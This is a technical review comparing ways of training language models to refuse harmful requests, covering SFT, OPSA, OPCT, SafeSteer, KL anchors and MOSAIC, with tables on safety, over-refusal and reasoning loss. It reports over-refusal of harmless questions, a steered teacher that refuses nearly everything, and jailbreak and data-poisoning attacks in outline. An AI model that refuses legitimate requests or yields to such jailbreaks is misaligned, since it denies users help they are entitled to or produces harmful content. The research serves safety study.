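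The teacher wasn't obviously unsafe, since o1-mini answered only 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts harmfully. But many of its training answers were not plain refusals. A judge model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which engage carefully with a sensitive subject, for example by discussing controversial history or steering through an unsafe role-play. Zhang and colleagues retrained the students on the simple refusals alone:

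| Model | Harmful answers: before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only | GSM8K: before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Without the boundary answers, two of the models became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it did with them. Most of the harm to safety therefore came from the content of o1-mini's answers. A student model may copy o1-mini's willingness to engage with a dangerous subject without the judgement that kept o1-mini's answers safe.

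The drop in arithmetic scores hardly changed, so the boundary answers don't explain it. Training on another model's wording might, but Zhang and colleagues never trained a student model on its own refusals, which would have tested this. They also included no ordinary instructions and used a learning rate 20 times that of Lee and colleagues. Either choice could lower arithmetic scores regardless of which model wrote the text.

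### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

In 2026, researchers studied this kind of loss using training data that contained no refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to everyday Alpaca prompts, then tested them on 200 problems from each of several benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but scores on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, which require long reasoning, fell sharply for some pairs of student and teacher. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

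Imitation of a weaker teacher does not fully explain the damage, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. The perplexity of the teacher's text only weakly predicted the damage. For example, lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

General damage to the weights didn't fit the results either. In one run, half the training examples carried a tag marking them as the student's own answers, and the other half carried a tag marking them as the teacher's. The trained student reasoned as well as before when given its own tag and badly when given the teacher's, even though the weights were the same in both cases.

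The researchers concluded that the student had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning in which it performed poorly. After training on text from Llama 8B, for instance, Qwen models stopped writing out their mathematics in their usual format. The best evidence for this explanation is that the loss was easy to reverse. A small amount of SFT on the student's own earlier chat answers, unrelated to the benchmarks, usually restored most of its performance. Starting the student's solution with a few lines from the original model also helped. When training updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models still recovered, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly.

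Another result supports ThinkSafe's use of an instruction. The researchers told each model to talk like a pirate, collected its answers, and trained it to produce them without the instruction. This did little or no damage, apart from lowering scores on IFEval, which directly penalises the pirate style. A model can apparently learn behaviour it would not show by default, provided that it reasons in its own way.

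If refusal training works the same way, some of the safety tax is a change of habit rather than a loss of ability, and developers could reverse it with brief retraining. But these experiments involved no refusals, so they don't show whether that retraining would also undo newly learned refusals.

### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a more general explanation than the one based on reasoning style, which concerns what the student copies. They found that the more a model's distribution changes on the new task, the more it forgets about other tasks. They measured this change as the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one on prompts from the new task.

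One study examined this in a small image classifier that had first learned some digits and some items of clothing. Researchers then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. This resembles refusal training, where many different refusals are equally acceptable.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared several sources of labels for SFT. One run used fixed labels, much like a stock refusal, with 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another drew labels from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. The two runs caused different amounts of forgetting at the same accuracy, but both fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, as did reinforcement learning. A quadratic fit to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures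 of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

The most relevant run used labels from the closest correct distribution. For each image, this is the network's original distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest rescaled, the same minimal target described earlier for refusals. This run caused less forgetting than any other, including reinforcement learning, even though each target was a single fixed label drawn at random from the distribution. So a rigid target can do very little damage if it comes from a correct distribution close to the network's original one.

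Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For the first two tasks, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. SFT on outside answers caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task. KL divergence again predicted forgetting, though less well, explaining 71% of the variation. They tested a closest-distribution dataset only on the image classifier, not on the language model.

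They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the model training on answers it already gives. This training makes the successful answers more likely, which moves the model towards a nearby distribution, whereas training on answers from another source can move it towards any distribution. In the chemistry task, a simpler method that samples the model's answers during training and runs SFT on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning.

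### When the model's own answers go stale

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that training on self-written text often does damage, although this account would suggest it is safe. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on the others. One SFT run used correct answers that the student had written before training, and another used answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, for the two smallest models. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

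| Model and training task | SFT on own stored answers | SFT on Llama 3.3 70B's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

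Training on the student's own answers did less damage than training on the larger model's answers in three rows and more in the other three. Both did far more damage than reinforcement learning, which mostly kept this advantage even without a KL penalty.

Replacing the answers during training helped. When the Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they reached at least about the same accuracy on the new task as with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Stored answers match what the model would write only at the start of training. As its weights change, the model would write something different, but SFT keeps pulling it back to the old text, which is also what makes a stock refusal rigid.

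KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across all the runs. For Llama on MMLU, training on the student's own answers led to a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's (39 against 48) but more forgetting. Divergences on Countdown were roughly ten to several hundred times those on the other tasks, so pooling the tasks may hide a closer relationship within each one.

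ThinkSafe also uses stored answers, yet it caused little loss of reasoning. The strength of the training may explain this. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for these two small models, and found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but also made the model learn the task less well. For ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues used LoRA on a small part of the network and included the model's answers to harmless prompts.

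### Whether this holds for refusals

Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* trained a model to refuse. Chen and colleagues used two safety tests only to check whether models forgot their existing safety training while learning something else.

KL divergence might also predict less for refusals. On the earlier harmful prompt, the original model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time, "Here" 20%, "I" 15% and "Sorry" 5%. If training cuts "Sure" and "Here" to a hundredth of their former probability, and "I" and "Sorry" keep their original ratio, the divergence from the original model to the trained one is 3.4 nats. If training also cuts "I" to a hundredth and leaves nearly all the probability on "Sorry", the divergence is 4.2 nats. Most of the divergence in this example therefore comes from refusing at all, whoever wrote the refusal. A model that already refused most harmful prompts would need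 less of this change, so the wording would account for a larger share of the divergence.

The closest evidence on refusals comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared ThinkSafe with two methods that sample fresh answers throughout training. One was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with a reward for safe answers. The other was on-policy self-distillation, which resembles OPSA but gives the frozen copy ThinkSafe's refusal instruction on harmful prompts and no instruction on harmless ones. They also tested a version of ThinkSafe that, on harmless prompts, matches the original model's distributions instead of its stored answers. All runs used Qwen3-0.6B.

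| Training | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with distributions on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The two methods with fresh answers scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning than ThinkSafe, as *Retaining by Doing* would predict, but this gap is far smaller than the losses in that paper. Changing only ThinkSafe's targets on harmless prompts closed nearly all of the gap without fresh answers. For this small model, at least, training on stored refusals in its own words did little harm to reasoning, and most of the remaining harm depended on how the training treated everything other than those refusals.

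## What happens when the same prompts are trained both ways?

Lee and colleagues compared stored refusals with on-policy self-distillation on one small model. Fu and colleagues made a similar comparison on five models and found a larger gap in favour of distributions as targets. But their method, OPSA, changes both the target and the text the model follows, so the gap could come from either change.

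### OPSA against stored answers

OPSA has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the model to act as the teacher. The copy in training is the student.
2. Let the student answer a prompt with no special instruction.
3. Give the teacher the same prompt and the student's answer, preceded by an instruction that the student never sees. On harmful prompts, it allows only a brief refusal. On harmless ones, it forbids refusals and safety disclaimers.
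4. At every token of the answer, move the student's next-token distribution towards the teacher's. The loss is the average of forward and reverse KL.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues reproduced ThinkSafe, which runs SFT on refusals the model was instructed to write. Both methods used SafeChain's prompts, updated every weight, and had the same learning rate and number of passes. In the table, "harmful answers" is an average over three tests, and "reasoning" is an average over GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP.

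| Model | Harmful answers: SFT | OPSA | Benign WildJailbreak prompts refused: SFT | OPSA | Reasoning: before | SFT | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 24.4% | 7.6% | 51.7% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 20.8% | 71.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 14.9% | 11.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 27.0% | 8.7% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
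| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 8.1% | 73.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

OPSA had a better composite safety score than SFT on all five models, by 4.00 points on average. This score is 100% minus the mean of the three harmful-answer rates and two over-refusal rates. OPSA also scored 3.04 points higher on reasoning. Relative to the untrained models, reasoning scores fell by an average of 3.5 points with SFT and 0.4 points with OPSA.

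There were exceptions where OPSA did worse than SFT. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.79% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts after OPSA, against 7.62% after SFT. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate on safe XSTest questions was 0.59 points higher after OPSA than after SFT, and the MBPP score was 0.37 points lower.

The reasoning gain came mostly from HumanEval (8.66 points) and GPQA (4.46), with smaller gains on MATH-500 (1.51) and GSM8K (0.89). HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each model tried each problem once. Qwen3-8B solved 82.9% of them before training, 81.7% after SFT on its own answers and 93.3% after OPSA, but it also solved 92.7% after SFT on SafeChain's answers. Safety training is unlikely to have improved the model's programming that much, so HumanEval scores may partly reflect how a model formats its answers or whether it finishes them within the 4,096-token limit.

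The methods also treated harmless prompts differently. ThinkSafe stored the answers the model gave with no added instruction, while OPSA explicitly instructed its teacher not to refuse. That instruction, rather than the form of the target, could explain why OPSA refused fewer benign WildJailbreak prompts on four of the models.

### A second comparison

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tested both methods on three models as baselines for their own method. They measured over-refusal with XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless questions that sound risky. They averaged reasoning scores across MATH-500, GPQA and two programming benchmarks.

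| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Harmless questions refused: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.5% | 88.7% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 96.7% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 74.7% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 70.4% | 93.4% | 4.2% | 12.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 65.7% |

OPSA's reasoning advantage disappeared when both methods used the same prompts. It scored slightly lower than ThinkSafe on two models and 0.9 points higher on the third. It also refused more harmless questions on all three, and most of the increase came from OKTest.

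OPSA was also the safer method on every model, by as much as 23 points, so the extra refusals may reflect stronger safety training. Liu and colleagues' results for a third method, plain on-policy self-distillation, support this reading. This method has the same form of target as OPSA but a different hidden instruction, and it fell between the other two on both safety and over-refusal for all three models. So the content of the instruction matters a good deal even when the form of the target stays the same.

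OPSA looks better when methods are compared at similar levels of safety. Training on STAR-1's stored answers, which a larger model wrote, made Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-7B almost as safe as OPSA did (88.3% and 92.0%). But those models refused 22.8% and 29.2% of the harmless questions, more than twice as many as after OPSA. The difference is fairly large, but besides using rigid targets instead of distributions, STAR-1 also has a different author, different prompts and far fewer examples. ThinkSafe's targets are just as rigid as STAR-1's, yet they caused the least over-refusal of all.

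### Where the corrections fall

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to where the training signal is concentrated. In their measurements on Qwen3-0.6B, the divergence between the untrained model and the instructed teacher peaked within the first 10 tokens and had largely faded by the 30th. It was large on compliant openings and also on formatting such as "Title" or a double asterisk.

SFT gives each token of a stored answer the same weight, so the first 10 tokens of a 200-token refusal make up only a twentieth of the terms in the loss. Most of the other terms concern wording that matters little once the model has begun to refuse. When a student matches a teacher's distribution, the signal is zero wherever the two already agree, so training concentrates on the tokens where they differ. When Fu and colleagues repeated the measurement on the trained models, SFT had made several of the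 compliant openings less likely but left much of the formatting unchanged, while OPSA had corrected both.

This result follows partly from the choice of measurement, which used the same kind of teacher and the same divergence that OPSA minimises, on prompts from the dataset used for training. Training on stored answers doesn't target that teacher's exact probabilities. A smaller divergence on harmful prompts also doesn't show how the model behaves on harmless ones.

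Attacks on the start of the answer are a more independent test. In one, Fu and colleagues inserted a first line of reasoning in which the model seems to have decided to help. After SFT, this attack succeeded between 0.2% and 14.3% of the time, depending on the model. After OPSA, it succeeded less often on all five models, and never on Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. We would expect this if practice on its own bad openings taught the model to recover from them. However, OPSA did worse than SFT on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request.

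Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of tokens carried 80% of the divergence, but 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Some were function words or details of the task. At others, the teacher and student ranked the same word first and differed only in how much probability they gave it. The hidden instruction changes the teacher's style as well as whether it helps, and a student that matches the teacher's full distribution learns both changes.

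To see whether this does harm, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on fresh samples but kept only the tokens that a word list marked as relevant to safety, about 9 per answer instead of about 650. Compared with training on all tokens, safety rose from 83.5% to 89.2% and reasoning rose from 60.5% to 61.2%, still below the 62.8% measured before training. The reasoning gain is smaller than the spread between repeated test runs on most benchmarks. So the unwanted style changes seem to have weakened the safety training more than they damaged reasoning.

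### OPCT on sycophancy and jailbreaks

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* compares OPCT with SFT on several kinds of behaviour. The teacher and student get different versions of the same request. For jailbreaks, the student gets the disguised request and the teacher gets the plain one, which it already refuses. For sycophancy, the student gets a multiple-choice question with a user's wrong opinion added, and the teacher gets the question alone.

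The student writes an answer, and both models compute the probability of each token in it. In the first example, the teacher gives "Sorry" 0.5, "I" 0.4 and "Sure" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the student writes "Sure", its log-probability exceeds the teacher's by ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If it writes "Sorry" or "I", the difference is −0.92 or −0.69, and training makes that word more likely. The average of these differences, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.75, which is the reverse KL divergence calculated in that example.

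At each step, the student learns how the teacher rates a single token and nothing about the alternatives, so OPCT matches the teacher's distribution only on average. If OPCT does less damage than SFT, the reason can't be that the student sees the teacher's full distribution at every token.

The SFT baseline trains the student to reproduce the teacher's stored answer to the plain version of each prompt. On the sycophancy task, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after OPCT, averaged over three models, and the ranking was the same for each model. For two of the models, the SFT data contained one stored answer per question, reused with about three different user opinions, whereas OPCT sampled four new answers to every prompt. It is also unclear which method had the higher learning rate, because SFT's was 0.00001 and the paper lists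 OPCT's for this task as 0.000005 in one place and 0.00005 in another.

The jailbreak experiment is closer to ordinary refusal training. It used 100 harmful requests, each with a disguised version. The two methods did about equally well on a fixed set of new jailbreaks. SFT let through 0%, 4.1% and 0% on the three models, and OPCT 0%, 0% and 1.1%.

The researchers then trained an attacker against each defended model with reinforcement learning and tested it on 83 new harmful requests. The May 2026 version of the paper gives four different accounts of how often this attacker beat the SFT models:

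| Place in the paper | Attacks that succeeded against SFT |
|---|---|
| Abstract | 13% on average (it gives a defence rate of 87%) |
| Introduction | 87% |
| Results section | 5% on average, with 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models |
| Appendix | 9.6% on average, with 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% on the three models |

The introduction's 87% is probably the abstract's defence rate, misreported as an attack rate. The other figures still differ by a factor of more than two, but they all show that OPCT let through about 1% of attacks or less, that it did better than SFT on both Qwen models, and that the methods roughly tied on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

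The paper gives no over-refusal rates for the jailbreak experiment, but it does report general ability:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | SFT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
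| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | IFEval | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

SFT did more damage overall, but OPCT also caused substantial losses. It lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and was not clearly better than SFT on that model's mathematics and instruction-following tests.

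### Why gpt-oss-20b collapsed

After SFT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Lost knowledge of science alone wouldn't explain a score so far below chance, so the model must have failed to give a usable answer to most of the questions, either because it refused them or because its output was broken.

A broken format is a plausible cause. gpt-oss-20b writes its reasoning and its final answer in separate channels. In an earlier sycophancy run, some of the SFT examples had no reasoning channel, and the researchers say these examples taught the model to skip reasoning and caused a collapse. They removed about 2,000 such examples and retrained the model. SFT still lowered its scores on the three benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, so the missing reasoning channels don't account for all the damage in that task. The paper doesn't mention a similar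 check on the jailbreak data.

Blanket refusal is also plausible. The jailbreak training included no ordinary requests to counteract the harmful ones. According to the paper, SFT made gpt-oss-20b refuse far more harmless requests, and Xue and colleagues' model refused nearly all arithmetic problems even though its training had a much larger share of harmless examples.

The training settings differed too. In the jailbreak experiment, SFT's learning rate was ten times OPCT's. Judging by the batch sizes and number of passes, SFT also made about 110 updates to the weights on gpt-oss-20b, while OPCT made about 16. OPCT's heavy losses of ability on Qwen3-8B came after about 150 updates. But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B had about 450 under OPCT and lost ability only on IFEval.

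A third task in the same paper shows that SFT on stored answers doesn't always cause such damage. The models learned to mention relevant safety facts, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler. SFT used three different stored answers for each of 5,616 prompts and went through the data once, at a fifth of the learning rate used for jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B's benchmark scores stayed about the same after training with either method. Varied answers, a single pass and a lower learning rate would all make a stored target less rigid, but the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

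### A teacher that refuses nearly everything

*SafeSteer* presents a more extreme case. Its teacher is the model with a refusal direction added to its internal activations at every token. This makes the teacher refuse almost any request, including questions about who Larry Page is and how to clean a showerhead. The table shows how often each version refused 805 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval.

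| Model | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100% |

The student could avoid copying this behaviour because it never trained on a harmless prompt. It saw 100 harmful prompts, once each, and the loss covered only 50 tokens, mostly words such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The models were also already safe, giving harmful answers to only 3% to 5% of the test prompts. Student and teacher would therefore both have refused most harmful prompts before training, leaving a fairly small error signal to affect other behaviour.

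The low level of over-refusal is impressive, but AlpacaEval consists of everyday requests. The paper doesn't test harmless questions that sound dangerous, which would have been a harder test. It also has no run that trains on 100 fixed refusals with the same number of updates. Such a short run might also have caused little over-refusal on everyday requests.

### Separating the target from the text

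OPSA, OPCT and SafeSteer all train on fresh samples from the student instead of stored answers, and use a teacher's probabilities as targets instead of fixed tokens. These changes go together in practice because the stored answers don't contain a next token for text the student has just written, so the teacher has to supply a target at every prefix.

The teacher could supply a single sampled token instead of a distribution, but as shown earlier, freshly sampled tokens are equivalent to the full distribution on average. A test of the target's form must therefore use stored text.

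Lee and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-0.6B come closest to training the same prompts both ways. Training on a teacher's distributions over stored harmless answers removed ThinkSafe's small loss in reasoning performance, and so did training on fresh text without a teacher's distributions, so either change seems to be enough by itself. But the differences were under two points on one small model, and none of the runs changed the form of the target for stored refusals.

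A few papers compare reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In both, the model trains on its own fresh answers, but in reinforcement learning it gets only a score for the whole answer. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of results. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the model that can read a written safety policy, and its SFT baseline uses safe answers from a separate data generator. "General ability" is the average of MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a mathematics test.

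| Model | Safe XSTest questions answered: before | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | General ability: before | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.0% | 73.2% | 79.4% | 90.0% | 24.7% | 21.3% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.4% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 88.8% | 43.8% | 38.0% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.4% | 80.0% | 86.2% | 90.4% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 52.1% |

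The three methods left the models about equally safe, with average attack success rates within about a point of each other. SFT reduced general ability by 3 to 6 points. Reinforcement learning avoided nearly all of that loss without a teacher distribution, so the protection probably didn't come from the distribution. Wu and colleagues didn't run SFT on self-written answers, so it could have come from either fresh text or the model's own wording.

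On over-refusal, by contrast, reinforcement learning was only slightly better than SFT on Qwen2.5-7B, while distillation was clearly better than both on all three models. Liu and colleagues also found less over-refusal with distillation. On Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning and plain on-policy self-distillation were equally safe, but reinforcement learning led the model to refuse 13.4% of harmless questions, compared with 6.8% for self-distillation. A teacher's token-by-token guidance may therefore help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is only indirect evidence about rigid targets, because reinforcement learning uses a single reward for a whole answer, not a fixed refusal text.

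The guidance can also make the student less helpful. In a pilot study in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), distillation from a teacher given a set of safety principles cut the student's helpfulness win rate from 50% to 25% and left it giving short, formulaic refusals, whereas reinforcement learning preserved helpfulness.

Some experiments keep using freshly generated text and change only how the student matches the distribution. SafeSteer extended the loss from 50 tokens to the whole vocabulary, which lowered the average of a mathematics and a programming score by 0.4 to 3.9 points. Switching from reverse to forward KL lowered it by 0.8 to 4.3 points. In a similar test on Qwen3-0.6B, Fu and colleagues found average over-refusal of 6.4% with their mixture of the two divergences, 8.5% with reverse KL and 10.3% with forward KL, although the versions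 that refused more were also safer. This 3.9-point range is wider than the average gap of 2.9 points between OPSA and SFT. Distillation-style methods therefore differ from one another about as much as they differ from SFT on the model's own outputs.

No published experiment on refusals seems to isolate the effect of the target's form, although one would be easy to run. Fu and colleagues had ThinkSafe's stored answers and a frozen teacher, so they could have trained one model to reproduce the stored tokens and another to match the teacher's distribution at each position in those answers. A third run, with SFT on refusals that the current model rewrites before each pass, would show how much fresh text contributes without a teacher's probabilities.

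## Can fixed refusals be kept from spreading by anchoring the rest of the model?

A developer can keep a fixed refusal target and still protect the model's other behaviour, either by adding a second loss that penalises change on harmless prompts or by restricting how training can change the weights. Both reduce the side effects of fixed refusals, but the protection is uneven and depends heavily on which prompts the developer chooses to protect.

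### The combined loss

A KL anchor adds a second term to the SFT loss:

loss = −ln p(refusal | harmful prompt) + λ × KL(p₀‖p) on harmless prompts

Here p is the model being trained, p₀ is the frozen reference model, and λ is the weight of the anchor. The second term compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position in a stored answer to each harmless prompt.

The anchor has no loss and no error signal at first, because p starts out equal to p₀, so it acts only once the model has drifted. In the earlier gardening example, prolonged training on "Sorry" raised that token from 1% to 4.1% and cut "I" from 4% to 1.0%. An anchor on the gardening question would then have a loss of 0.04 nats. Its error signal would be about 0.03 on "Sorry" and −0.03 on "I", which pushes both back towards their original values. The rigid target keeps pushing the other way, and λ determines where the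 two balance.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how strongly an anchor resists new refusals. Suppose the reference model opens its answer to a harmless question with "Sure" 99% of the time and "Sorry" 1%, and training has moved these to 70% and 30%. Forward KL, with the reference model first, is 0.31. Reverse KL is 0.78, and its error signal is about 2.7 times as strong as forward KL's. This is because reverse KL most heavily penalises responses the reference model would hardly ever give, such as new refusals. The two are nearly equal for small drifts. Both KL anchors described below use forward KL.

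An anchor directly affects only the prompts it includes and affects others through the similarity kernel, so the choice of prompts matters a good deal. This fits the earlier result from Xue and colleagues, in which 248 harmless examples close to the refused prompts helped more than 22,000 general ones.

An early method from 2024 applied the anchor before the refusals. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues used a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They first trained the model so that adding the vector barely changed its output distributions on benign prompts, then used the vector to resist attacks. Their best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks compared with the original Llama 2 7B chat model, and was almost as helpful on ordinary requests.

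### Refusing part of a topic

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. In one of their test pairs, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request to argue that the force enforced the policy maliciously.

They instructed the model to refuse about 40,000 manipulative requests and stored its answers. A single attempt failed to produce a refusal for 20% of the prompts, but repeated attempts with a stronger instruction reduced this to 0.2%. They trained the model with cross-entropy on the refusals and forward KL on every harmless prompt. Only the LoRA matrices were trainable, so switching them off gave the reference distribution for the KL term without a second copy of the model.

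Training on the refusals for four passes, with no harmless prompts, raised the refusal rate on manipulative political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. Refusals also spread far beyond politics. Harmful answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, while refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 2% to 74%.

Anchoring on about 5,000 general harmless prompts from SafeChain prevented much of this over-refusal. How much depended on the stored answers that accompanied the prompts:

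| Refusals in the training data | XSTest refusals, anchor on SafeChain's answers | XSTest refusals, anchor on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per prompt, failures dropped | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| One attempt per prompt, failures given a neutral refusal from another prompt | 25.2% | 4.4% |

The target was the reference model's distribution in every case, and the stored answers supplied only the prefixes at which training compared the two models. The anchor therefore seems to work better on text that the model would write itself. However, López-Ávila and colleagues had checked that the model's own answers were not refusals, but had not checked SafeChain's. The harmful-answer rate also rose modestly.

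The second row includes about 8,000 borrowed refusals. Like stock phrases, these fit any prompt, so they may have spread more easily under the weaker anchor. The better anchor removed the difference. But in other runs, XSTest rates differed by up to 8 points between two random seeds, so the 10-point gap between the rows is only suggestive.

The experiments show that an anchor can limit over-refusal. They did not test mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so they don't show whether an anchor also protects capability.

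### Control tokens and paired teachers

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and freezes the whole model. It trains only a few *control tokens*, which are learned vectors that go before the prompt. Each restricted category, such as alcohol or betting, has its own tokens, and the developer inserts the ones that suit the audience. Without any tokens, the model is identical to the original.

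With the tokens in place, the model learns to give a fixed refusal to prompts in the active categories. For all other prompts, training combines ordinary SFT with a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the same model without the tokens. The SFT baseline used LoRA, and its training data also included harmless examples. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Restricted prompts refused: one category active | Four active | Other prompts refused: one category active | Four active |
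|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.4% | 98.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, two tokens per category | 99.8% | 100% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per category | 99.8% | 100% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

MMLU accuracy with one category active was 54.7% after SFT and 55.1% with MOSAIC, compared with 55.2% for the original model. These differences are small, so an anchor had little capability loss to prevent.

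The lower over-refusal rate is not clearly due to the anchor either. The two-token version had the same KL loss as the five-token one but refused nearly as many other prompts as the SFT model. In a separate ablation, however, Peng and colleagues found less over-refusal with the KL term than without it, so the anchor probably helps somewhat.

They also varied λ and found that over-refusal was lowest between 0.8 and 1.2 and rose on either side. They attribute the rise at high values to a safety boundary that generalises too far. That explanation doesn't fit the loss very well, because a larger λ pulls the model harder towards a reference that answers these prompts.

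*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, by Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), uses distributions for both the refusals and the anchor. Its method, ROPD, repairs a model that has learned a useful skill, such as writing SQL database queries, from data that an attacker has mixed with harmful answers. The original safe model, kept frozen as a teacher, supplies the target distribution on harmful prompts. The attacked model, also a frozen teacher, supplies it on SQL prompts because it has the skill. Although "on-policy" normally means that the student trains on answers it writes itself, the published algorithm uses only stored examples.

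Removing the second teacher shows what the anchor contributes. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with the minimal prompt format used in the repair and with the model's usual chat format.

| Training | SQL accuracy: minimal format | Chat format | Harmful answers: minimal format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked model | 60.3% | 60.0% | 62.7% | 26.6% |
| Both teachers | 60.7% | 61.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
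| Safety teacher only | 56.3% | 53.6% | 23.0% | 1.9% |

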